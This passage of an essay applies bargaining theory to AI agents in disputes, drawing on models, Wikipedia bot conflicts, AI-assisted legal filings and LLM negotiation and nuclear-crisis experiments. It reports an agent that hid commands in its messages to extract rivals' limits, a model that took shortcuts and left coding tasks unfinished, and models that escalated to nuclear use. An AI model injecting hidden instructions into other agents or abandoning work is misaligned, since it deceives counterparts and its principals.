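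Real people are unlikely to accept such terms so readily. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that fairness, learning and rationality all affected the outcome, and that people tended to refuse unfair offers. A share of 92 per cent is better read as a measure of the pressure on the human than as a forecast. But if the human refuses, the agent loses much less in each round than the human does.

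Unequal patience can also prevent a deal, even when both sides know all the facts. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies wars that take time to finish and in which each side holds part of the disputed prize until the end. In an invented example, a war lasts ten rounds and costs each side 0.10 per round. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning but holds only 20 per cent of the territory during the fighting, and B holds the rest.

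| Discount factors | Share A needs to prefer peace | Share B needs to prefer peace | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.99 | 73% | 25% | Yes |
| Both 0.90 | 34% | 53% | Yes |
| A 0.99, B 0.90 | 73% | 53% | No |

The impatient B will probably lose, but it cares mostly about the ten rounds in which it keeps the territory. The patient A cares mostly about what comes afterwards. Both would gain from an agreement that B keeps the territory for ten rounds and then hands it over, but B would have no reason to do so when the time came.

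Spaniel and colleagues cite the Tamil Tigers, who ran a separate state in part of Sri Lanka for more than two decades before the government defeated them. In their model, peace is certain if the two sides are equally patient, and also if the war would end immediately or never. By this reasoning, giving a patient agent to only one side could be more dangerous than giving one to both.

### Agents built never to yield

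The players in these models will all accept a good enough offer. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) add a small chance that a player is completely stubborn. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and never accepts less.

Flexible players then have a reason to imitate stubborn ones. A player who changes its demand reveals that it is flexible. Abreu and Gul show that, when players can make offers frequently, a player who reveals this does no better than if it had accepted the opponent's demand, because the opponent can keep pretending to be stubborn. Each player therefore sticks to its opening demand and waits for the other to give in. This is a war of attrition, even though the players could divide the prize any way they liked.

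Suppose both players demand 70 per cent, each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, and both discount the future at 1 per cent a day. Abreu and Gul's formula gives a concession rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.75 per cent a day. After about 400 days, every flexible player has given in. A flexible player expects 30 per cent, the same as if it had accepted the other's demand on the first day. Delay therefore destroys more than 40 per cent of the value of the prize. If both players are ten times as patient, the waiting can last 4,000 days, and the loss is the same.

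Nearly all of this loss comes from late agreements, since only one pair in 400 consists of two stubborn players who never settle.

If one player is more patient than the other, the impatient one usually gives in immediately. Suppose an agent discounts the future at 1 per cent a day and a human at 10 per cent, with everything else as before. To keep the human willing to wait, a flexible agent would have to give in often enough to make the overall concession rate 7.5 per cent a day, so an agent still holding out after 40 days is almost certainly stubborn. The human's rate is 0.75 per cent a day, so the human would need about 400 days to look equally stubborn. Because of this difference, the human gives in at the start with a probability of about 93 per cent.

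This reverses the strange result in the simple endurance contest, where the side that lost more by waiting won more often. That result still holds only in the few cases where the human doesn't give in at the start, after which the agent concedes faster.

When stubborn players are very rare on both sides, the delay disappears in almost all versions of Abreu and Gul's model. If players might also stick to any of a wide range of demands, the two sides divide the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates. An agent whose discount rate is a tenth of a human opponent's gets 91 per cent of the prize, much as in Rubinstein's model.

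Rarity isn't always enough to prevent delay, however. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, find that delay returns if only the seller knows whether its production cost is low or much higher, and the cost is likely enough to be low. The buyer then gains by offering a price that only a low-cost seller could accept, and a high-cost seller holds out.

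Complete stubbornness is presumably unusual among people, but it may be common among agents, because anyone can instruct a program never to accept less than a fixed share. If half the agents on each side really were stubborn and their demands were incompatible, a quarter of the disputes between the two sides would never end. Each principal would still have a reason to use a stubborn agent, since in Abreu and Gul's model a player who is more likely to be stubborn gets better terms. But if both principals used such agents, neither would get anything.

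Ramos-Mercado applies the model to wars and finds that pauses in the fighting slow down concessions, because each side loses less by holding out. In his data on wars since the 1820s, a day of talks during a pause in major battles is associated with more fighting afterwards. He warns that the correlation alone doesn't establish causation, though a further statistical test points in the same direction. If he is right about the mechanism, replacing soldiers with cheap machines could slow concessions in the same way.

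Parties can also be stubborn because backing down is hard. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models players who can commit to a demand because they lose something by conceding. How firmly they can commit depends on the demand. Players who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but delay is possible otherwise. A human negotiator who backs down may lose face or a job, but a program loses nothing unless its designers or its principal attach a penalty. In this respect, software could be easier to settle with than people.

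### Which costs the agent counts

A conflict between tireless agents still uses computing time, interrupts trade and may destroy assets. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) shows that recurring costs can change how bargaining ends. In its model, a buyer and a seller take turns to make offers, and only the buyer knows what the item is worth to it. If waiting only makes a deal less valuable to them, they never break off the talks, because continuing is never worse than having no deal. If each round also has a cost, they may trade at once, trade later or walk away immediately, depending on how that cost compares with what they could gain.

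An agent responds to such costs only if its goal includes them. Suppose the agents of two firms are fighting over a contract worth 100, and the dispute costs each firm 1 a day, 0.1 in computing and 0.9 in lost trade. If the agents count both costs, each has a 1 per cent chance of conceding each day, the dispute lasts 50 days on average, and each firm expects to lose 50. If they count only computing, the daily chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the dispute lasts 500 days on average. Each agent still expects to spend 50 on the costs it counts, but its firm loses 500 on average, five times what the contract is worth.

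The finding that lower costs don't change the expected loss therefore holds only when the agents count everything their principals lose. If they ignore even the computing bill, they behave as if the contest were free, and it goes on until somebody intervenes or the money runs out.

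## What has happened where machines already carry on a conflict?

Machines already do part of the work in some conflicts, so parts of this theory can be checked against events. They usually take over one human task, such as serving at the front or writing a legal claim, while people still decide when to stop. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when one source of fatigue is removed than of how conflicts would go if software ran them from start to finish.

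### Unmanned weapons

Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, argues that autonomous weapons would remove two of the usual limits on a war. Salinas, an American army officer, observes that human units usually surrender or withdraw long before they lose the means to resist, and expects autonomous ones to fight to the last machine, limited only by fuel and wear. A government could also keep a small war going for longer because few of its own people would die, and he doubts that anyone would protest to bring "our machines" home.

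His point about protest fits the American drone campaign in Pakistan, which lasted from 2004 to 2018 without a large movement at home to end it. But pilots in crewed aircraft would also have faced little risk there, so the lack of protest may have more to do with fighting from the air than with using drones.

Survey experiments can separate the two by giving randomly chosen groups the same scenario with different weapons. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran a series of these experiments on Americans and describe the effects of drones on support as "important but nuanced". This does not show that drones make the public indifferent to a war. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study, adds that earlier experiments on autonomous weapons asked almost only Americans, often about "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated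 approval. Answers about such targets are also a poor guide to how people would feel about a long war with another state, where a settlement is possible.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, looks at a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In its formal model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs of war or raising the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase a US rival's incentive to use force.

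The dissertation is about how wars start, but the same quantities matter for ending them. Lower economic costs and higher political benefits both reduce the net loss from fighting, which narrows Fearon's bargaining range. A better chance of winning moves the range in one side's favour without narrowing it, provided both sides agree on how much the new weapons help, but they may well disagree if the weapons are untried. Consistent with this, the dissertation advises the United States to favour technology that improves the chance of success and makes forces cheaper to mobilise, so that a promise to defend the third country becomes more credible. It does not recommend concentrating on making the fighting itself cheaper.

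The dissertation's findings on public opinion give Salinas little support. In its hypothetical scenario, robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. But support for a hypothetical intervention is a poor measure of war-weariness, and Russians may be reluctant to tell a researcher what they think of a war.

The ability to keep fighting at low cost could also shorten disputes by making threats more credible. In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Amy Zegart argues that a state with drones can sustain a long conflict and make precise punishment almost certain, and that drones also change the relative costs of war. She disputes the view that drones are poor tools for making threats, which rests partly on the idea that a threat seems most convincing when it is costly, because only a determined state would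 make it. In her survey of 259 foreign military officers, costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed.

Her argument resembles the lopsided solution to the endurance contest, in which one side gives way at once because it is certain the other will stay. Without that certainty, lowering one side's costs can make the war last longer. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and A's daily cost falls from 1 to 0.1 while B's stays at 1. In the random-quitting solution, B's daily chance of quitting depends on A's cost, so it also falls by 90%, and the average contest lengthens from 50 days to about 91.

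The advantage may also disappear once both sides have it. When Zegart made her case, only nine countries had used armed drones in combat, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. In Ukraine both sides now use them on a large scale, and neither has persuaded the other to give way. Drones haven't spared soldiers either, as Russia's record losses in October show. Strong states have not yet fought a long war in which most of the losses are machines, so nobody knows how patient the public would be with one.

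### Mines that expire

A landmine can keep killing long after the people who laid it have made peace, because it can't receive an order to stop. The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, mentions their severe consequences "for years after emplacement" in its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*.

A less sweeping treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires some mines to expire. It came into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Its time limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter. They also apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the soldiers fence, mark and guard the area.

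The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* requires each of these mines to have two mechanisms. The first makes the mine destroy itself, and must work in at least 90 per cent of mines within 30 days. The second is a back-up called self-deactivation, which the French text defines as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days.

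The back-up is a form of depletion that the designer has chosen in advance. Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tries to move it. The protocol forbids a self-deactivating mine from having one that would keep working after the mine has deactivated.

The time limits run from when soldiers lay the mine, regardless of when the war ends. Mines laid on the last day of a war can therefore kill people for weeks after it ends, while mines laid in the first month expire during the fighting, and the army has to replace them if it still wants the barrier. The limits are design standards that real mines may fail to meet. Even after a mine deactivates, someone still has to clear its explosive.

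The exception for guarded minefields makes sense because soldiers who are present can keep civilians out and remove the mines before they leave. The treaty requires an expiry date where no one can be counted on to do that.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

The bots that edit Wikipedia come closer to a two-sided conflict. Volunteers run these programs to repair links, remove vandalism and do other routine work. One bot can revert another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the article, and the second bot can then undo that change.

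*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2017) examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese edition. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years.

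These totals make bots look more prone to conflict than they were, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore don't conclude that bots fight more than humans. They thought the reverts showed real disagreement, mostly between bots that maintained links between languages. Wikidata, a central database, began to take over those links in 2013, and they believe the conflict then stopped.

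In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker doubted that there had been much conflict. Both were experienced Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation that runs it, so they knew the system well but were not outsiders. They collected 561,936 reverts of one bot by another on articles in seven languages, up to the end of 2016. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never responded on the same article. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was more than about two months old.

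Nearly 96 per cent of the reverts between bots came from two routine tasks: updating links between languages and repairing redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the right article. For example, a human editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around a dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both were running the same code, and any disagreement was between the two human editors.

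The studies also seem to have counted replies differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, apparently across all the articles they edited. Two bots that tidied up after people on different pages could therefore look as if they were fighting each other.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that no more than 4 per cent of the reverts between Wikipedia's bots were genuine conflict, and more likely about 0.5 per cent, or some 3,000. This contradicts the idea that the bots were constantly at war, but the few real conflicts are the most relevant here.

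In one conflict between Wikipedia bots, FrescoBot shortened links that Mathbot's daily update lengthened again. They made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT was programmed to restore. Those two bots made 41 reverts on a single article in four days, and 396 across all affected pages.

Nothing in these programs seems to have made the fortieth revert less likely than the first. Each exchange went at the pace the bots' schedules allowed, and ended when people told a developer, who fixed the code. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found.

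It helped that the developers usually wanted the same thing. Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, stresses in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing. When people disagreed over whether Mathbot's lists should link to redirects, dozens argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before reaching a consensus. Wikipedia also lets any administrator block a malfunctioning bot, whereas two states at war have no authority above them that can step in this way.

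### Claims that people used to drop

Many disputes between people never reach court because pursuing them is tiring and complicated. AI tools have made it much easier to write a claim. In August 2026, the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, issued guidance stating that AI lowers the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to make some applicants give up before lodging a claim (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Part of what stopped these applicants was reluctance to begin rather than fatigue.

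The Fair Work Commission received a record 44,075 claims in the year to June 2025, then 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says the rise began roughly when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026) reports a 41 per cent rise in unfair dismissal applications. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* notes that Hatcher attributes the increase to older types of claim, although the Commission has also gained new powers since 2022.

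*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports preliminary research by the Commission in which between 40 and 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal and related cases used AI. That alone doesn't show that AI led them to apply, since many might have applied anyway.

Other public bodies have seen similar increases. *AI agents are flooding public services with requests* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by Chris Schmitz of 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Complaints to the British housing ombudsman, for example, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. In most of the 84 cases, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose at an increasing rate. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the increases, and because he was looking for surges, his study may leave out services whose numbers stayed steady.

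The most detailed evidence comes from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million entries in court records, each for a step in a case such as a motion, a response or an order.

| | Before capable AI tools | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a self-represented party, per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
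| Share of all civil cases | 11% | 16.8% |
| Entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Entries per case with lawyers, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The rise has continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 self-represented cases in 2026 by May. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing, and is almost absent from complex areas such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent from early 2026.

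Shah and Levy describe a pattern but don't claim to have proved its cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies also cut back their enforcement work on behalf of such people. The response also questions the reliability of AI detectors. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that self-represented filings also rose around the 2008 recession.

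The debt explanation fits the figures poorly. If more people were being sued, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled to 39,167. Hard times could also give people more reasons to sue, however. The retreat of federal enforcement may help explain the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 per cent in 2024. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of the 18 per cent.

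So AI is probably responsible for a good part of the increase. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds a very similar rise in about 2.8 million filings. Complaints that look AI-written come disproportionately from first-time filers, as we would expect if AI were leading people to file who would once have let the matter drop.

The cases are busier than before, but they don't last longer. In their first 180 days, self-represented cases now produce 38 per cent more entries and cases with lawyers 23 per cent more, yet the share of self-represented cases that finish in that time is within its usual range. This is likely because a judge can end a lawsuit whether or not the parties are ready to stop. Among self-represented cases that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before the change and 63 per cent after it. *The New Pro Se* finds that complaints with signs of AI writing are more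 likely to be dismissed and tend to end at an earlier stage.

The courts therefore do most of the extra work. Entries per court from self-represented cases in their first 180 days have risen by 158 per cent. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file ever more, but the number of disputes resolved does not rise to match.

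The Australian government responded in June 2026 by introducing a bill that would let the Fair Work Commission decide some matters on written evidence alone and bar people who repeatedly bring baseless claims from bringing more (Rose, 2026, *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*).

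## Do AI agents wear each other down when they bargain?

Experiments with language-model agents let the agents decide when a dispute stops, a decision people still made on Wikipedia and in the courts. Each agent gets a goal and some instructions, exchanges messages with another agent, and chooses whether to concede, hold out or leave. The stakes are small, such as the price of a chair or a hundred imaginary dollars, but researchers can run thousands of these disputes and change one thing at a time. If agents wear each other down, they should sometimes accept a repeated request that they refused at first.

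### A tournament of 120,000 negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent then bargained with every other, in roughly 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. They bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and over a lease and a job offer, where each side could give way on one issue to gain on another. Either agent could walk away without a deal.

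Nearly a third of the negotiations ended without a deal. To see why some agents avoided this, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance. Their estimates imply that the chance of a deal over the chair rises from about 55 per cent for the coldest agents to 73 per cent for the warmest. Dominance had no detectable effect on the chance of a deal.

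Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly less per deal. In the lease and job negotiations, the warmest agents could expect about 260 points more than the coldest, on a base of 1,200. When those negotiations ended in a deal, the warmest agents got about 60 points less than the coldest, on a base of 1,800, and the most dominant got about 40 more than the least dominant. These tendencies are weak, since warmth and dominance together explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in points.

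The agent that claimed the most for itself relied on neither. It hid commands in its messages that tricked rivals into revealing what they would accept. This gave it the kind of private information that, in Slantchev's account, states have to fight to get. But its rivals rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

People wrote warmth into an agent's instructions before any talks began. The published results don't show whether agents softened as the talks went on. The competition also rewarded agents for agreeing in few turns, which gave people a reason to write agents that settled early.

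### Asking up to ten times

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether pressure works. One agent, the requester, tries to raise money for a cause. The other, the holder, is told that it has won $100 in a lottery and may give some away if this seems reasonable, but that its priority is to keep as much as possible. The requester can appeal to emotion, urgency or logic but must not threaten or deceive. Each side gets up to ten turns, and a third model records any sum the holder promises. Fifteen agents played each other in both roles, for 1,049 games in all.

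The identity of the holder explained 47 per cent of the variance in how much money changed hands, and the identity of the requester explained 2 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between games played by the same pair of agents. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two agents that Sadab and colleagues had trained to persuade were unusually generous. Without these extreme agents, the holder explained 22 per cent of the variance and the requester 4 per cent.

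The type of appeal made no real difference either. Holders gave 19.8 per cent of their money in the half of the games where the requester spoke for one identifiable person, and 22.0 per cent in the half where it spoke for a group in a crisis, a gap small enough to be chance. Skill in one role also didn't carry over to the other. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30 per cent of its money as a holder.

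| What the holder had given by the end | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Something, but less than half | 36% |
| Exactly half | 3% |
| More than half, but not everything | 3% |
| Everything | 11% |

Sadab and colleagues argue that holders did not give way gradually over many turns, because that would have spread outcomes across the upper half of the range, where there are almost none. But in more than a third of games the holder gave something less than half, which could also happen if the holder was giving way slowly and the game ran out of turns.

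The timing of the first gift removes most of this doubt. If holders were tiring, the concession rate should have risen as the game went on, but it fell sharply after the first turn. Holders gave something in 557 games, and in 398 of these they started on the first turn. Leaving out 35 games in which the requester's program failed at the start, the concession rate on the first turn was about 39 per cent. Of the holders that refused then, 26 per cent gave way in the next nine turns, an average of about 3 per cent a turn.

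The caution about long wars applies here too, because holders still refusing on the fifth turn are mostly the stubborn ones. A low average could hide a few that are weakening. But repeated asking can have overcome an initial refusal in at most 159 games, or 15 per cent of the total.

Asking again may have worked better on holders that had already started to give. Holders whose first gift was 5 dollars or less went on to give everything in 4 per cent of games. Those whose first gift was between 25 and 50 dollars did so in 80 per cent. Pressure may have worked on weak holders, or generous holders may have done what they would have done for anyone who asked twice.

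Holders that refused the opening request more often lost less overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). Sadab and colleagues estimate that twenty opening requests would be enough to rank a group of agents almost as well as the full tournament did.

### Training an agent to give in or to refuse

Sadab and colleagues suspected that this habit of refusing came from training, and they changed it in both directions. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 persuasive conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never declined a request. The conversations contained no instructions to be generous. As a holder, the model gave away 12 per cent of its money before this training and 84 per cent afterwards. Its chance of giving something on the first turn rose from 14 to 71 per cent.

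To produce the opposite change, they collected 842 replies from two of the holders that had lost almost nothing and trained an even smaller model to imitate them. Its losses fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. They also trained a copy of that model on replies from successful requesters, then played the trained and untrained versions against each other. The table shows how much of the money the requester got.

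| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The trained holder stayed through all ten turns and kept the full 100 dollars in 98 per cent of its games. In Abreu and Gul's model, even a small chance that an opponent is completely stubborn can delay a settlement. Training on 842 examples produced an agent that was stubborn nearly all the time, which suggests that such agents will be easy to make. But each result comes from a single small AI model, and larger ones may respond differently.

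The game is also very one-sided. The holder gains nothing by agreeing and loses nothing by continuing to refuse, so unlike a player in the endurance contest, it never has a reason to quit. The game therefore tests only the effect of repeated pressure, which was small. Some of the holder's apparent firmness may reflect how closely each model follows the instruction to keep the money. The game lasts only ten turns, and an agent that refuses ten requests might still give in after a thousand.

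However, some research has found that language models give in to human opponents. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites one study in which people easily exploited models through persistence and adversarial prompts, and another in which models conceded where a person would have held out. After a refusal, a person can try a quite different approach, which may matter more than how often they ask.

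### When both sides could gain from a deal

In most disputes, unlike the lottery game, both sides could gain by settling. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such disputes with TERMS-Bench, a simulation of haggling over a price. Each model played 1,800 episodes against a program with a hidden limit on what it would pay or accept. When a deal was possible, twelve of the models reached one at least 95 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o-mini did so only 52 per cent of the time. Every agent in the 2025 competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so many of the impasses there probably came from that model's weakness and are poor evidence of how newer agents would bargain.

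In a third of the episodes, no price fell within both sides' limits, so any agreement would have meant a loss for the model. Only one of about 7,800 such episodes ended in an agreement. The program's pressure almost never pushed the models into losing deals, although some, such as GLM-5.1, sometimes made offers beyond their own limits.

The program was built to yield, with a formula that makes it more likely to accept an offer as the rounds run out. A model could therefore get a deal by waiting, so the high rate of deals in the other episodes doesn't show that the models were willing to yield. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that moved only 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards its limit with each offer, and it still got a deal 92 per cent of the time.

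TERMS-Bench also required the models to estimate the other side's limit, urgency and attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) in every round. Over ten rounds, every leading model's overall error stayed level or grew. This counts against the idea that tireless agents will settle because bargaining corrects their mistaken estimates, though the largest errors were about attitude, not the limit. Each model also kept its own style of conceding against all six kinds of opponent the program could imitate.

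In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) penalised delay itself, which none of these episodes did. They used a set of games that includes a version of Rubinstein's bargaining game. Each round reduced the prize's value to a player by between zero and 20 per cent, depending on the game, and both players got nothing if they never agreed.

The thirteen models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, settled quickly. They made 92,800 decisions in 33,700 games, which is fewer than three per game, and even an immediate agreement takes two. They also didn't haggle endlessly when the game had a very distant end unknown to them. In those games, they together kept 3 to 4 percentage points more of the prize than in games with a limit of twelve rounds.

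### Refusing for a hundred rounds

In August 2026, developers who wanted to win entered hundreds of agents in a competition based on the same games. The opponents were people, language-model agents and hand-written programs, so the results aren't about language models alone.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program with fixed rules and used its games to estimate the smallest share that opponents would accept. In one typical setting, their program lost 5 per cent of the prize's value each round. The estimated minimum was 51 or 52 per cent for an opponent that lost nothing by waiting and 28 per cent for one that lost 20 per cent a round. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes talks with no set end, gives 100 per cent and 17 per cent. Opponents would therefore accept less when they lost more by waiting, as theory predicts, but the difference was much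 smaller than predicted.

Srivastava and Aqlan also looked at 19,454 opponents that had both refused and accepted offers in the same game. For 93 per cent of them, a fixed minimum share could explain every answer. Opponents that were wearing down should eventually have accepted offers no better than ones they had refused earlier. But this is weaker evidence against fatigue than it looks, because the program normally raised its offer after a refusal, so opponents seldom had the chance to accept what they had already turned down.

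Some of the holdouts lasted far longer than ten turns. Games with no announced end stopped at a hidden limit. Arnold (2026) reports in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* that holdouts reached it near round 100, and Srivastava and Aqlan's games without a deal ended between rounds 95 and 101. The players in these games had still not settled, even though by then a player that lost 5 per cent a round had less than 1 per cent of the prize left to win.

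The competition's price negotiations had no penalty for delay. Arnold found that stalled negotiations ended only when one side walked away. Arnold's own agent therefore had a rule to accept any profitable offer that had stopped changing.

Opponents could also become tougher with time. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) found that the same named opponents accepted 45 per cent of near-equal offers at first and 33 per cent 18 hours later. Presumably the agents, or the people improving them, had learned that holding out worked.

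Something similar happened within single games, where a seller advised a buyer over twenty rounds. When the seller recommended every product, good or bad, buyers bought 78 per cent of the time in the first round and 46 per cent by the sixth. Repeated pressure made them less compliant, most likely because they had seen that the advice was worthless.

### Loops, long conversations and early endings

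Agents can also fail to settle even when neither is firm. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two agents with aggressive instructions bargained on behalf of self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Their claims added up to 115 per cent of what there was to share, and still did after five rounds. Both agents adjusted their bids, but the changes offset each other. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which an agent responds to each refusal by repeating the same approach in new words. The remedy it proposes starts with a separate program that detects the deadlock, since the agents tend not to break out by themselves.

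Milder delays are common too. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the theoretical prediction of 1.25. They spent some of the extra time haggling over price when the quantity was no longer in dispute.

Looping is almost the opposite of fatigue, because the agent repeats itself as readily as it did at the start, much like the Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits.

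But a language model can run out of room in a long exchange. It works from its context, the text of the conversation so far, which has a maximum length. Performance can suffer well before that limit. Philippe Laban and colleagues reported in 2025 that models did 39 per cent worse, on average over six tasks, when users gave their instructions piece by piece over several turns instead of all at once. Models that went wrong early in the conversation tended not to recover.

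In the same year, Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. Every model had some runs that broke down, a few of them into loops of irrelevant messages. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a full window does not seem to have caused them.

This kind of decline fits part of the definition of fatigue, because the agent's ability falls after it has been running for a long time. But the decline doesn't particularly tend to bring peace. A confused negotiator may concede too much, forget what the other side has already offered, or repeat a demand that it had dropped. The principal can also reverse the decline by starting a fresh copy of the agent with a short summary of the talks, which is quicker than giving a rifleman four days' relief.

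The closest resemblance to fatigue comes from a programming agent developed by Cognition. In 2025 the company reported that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". An agent like this is not strictly tireless, because it becomes less likely to persist as the work goes on.

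But the fall depends on how much room the model thinks it has, so it is more like a response to a deadline or dwindling supplies than like fatigue. Cognition reduced it by giving the model a much larger context window than it would let the model use. An opponent can't rely on a weakness that the principal can remove with a setting, and later models may not have it. None of this work involved negotiation, so it is unclear whether an agent that thought it was running out of room would settle, walk away or repeat its last offer.

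## How do AI models act in simulated conflicts where conceding means losing?

In the bargaining experiments, agents that gave way risked only a smaller share of imaginary money, whereas a government that gives way in a war can lose territory or fall from power. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the fullest test of how language models act when the fictional stakes are that high, a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which no model ever made a concession. The models may be unyielding, or the game may just have given them no reason to yield.

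### A tournament of nuclear crises

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took part. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

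The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne numbered these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres), but the models saw only descriptions in words. At 0, a side returns its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In each of the eight options below 0, a side concedes something, even if only a symbolic gesture of restraint.

No model chose any of those eight options. The mildest action any model chose was the return to the start line, which was used 45 times and made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. A losing model sometimes fought less hard, but it never offered a concession. In 95 per cent of games at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use, though this count includes two higher options that are only threats.

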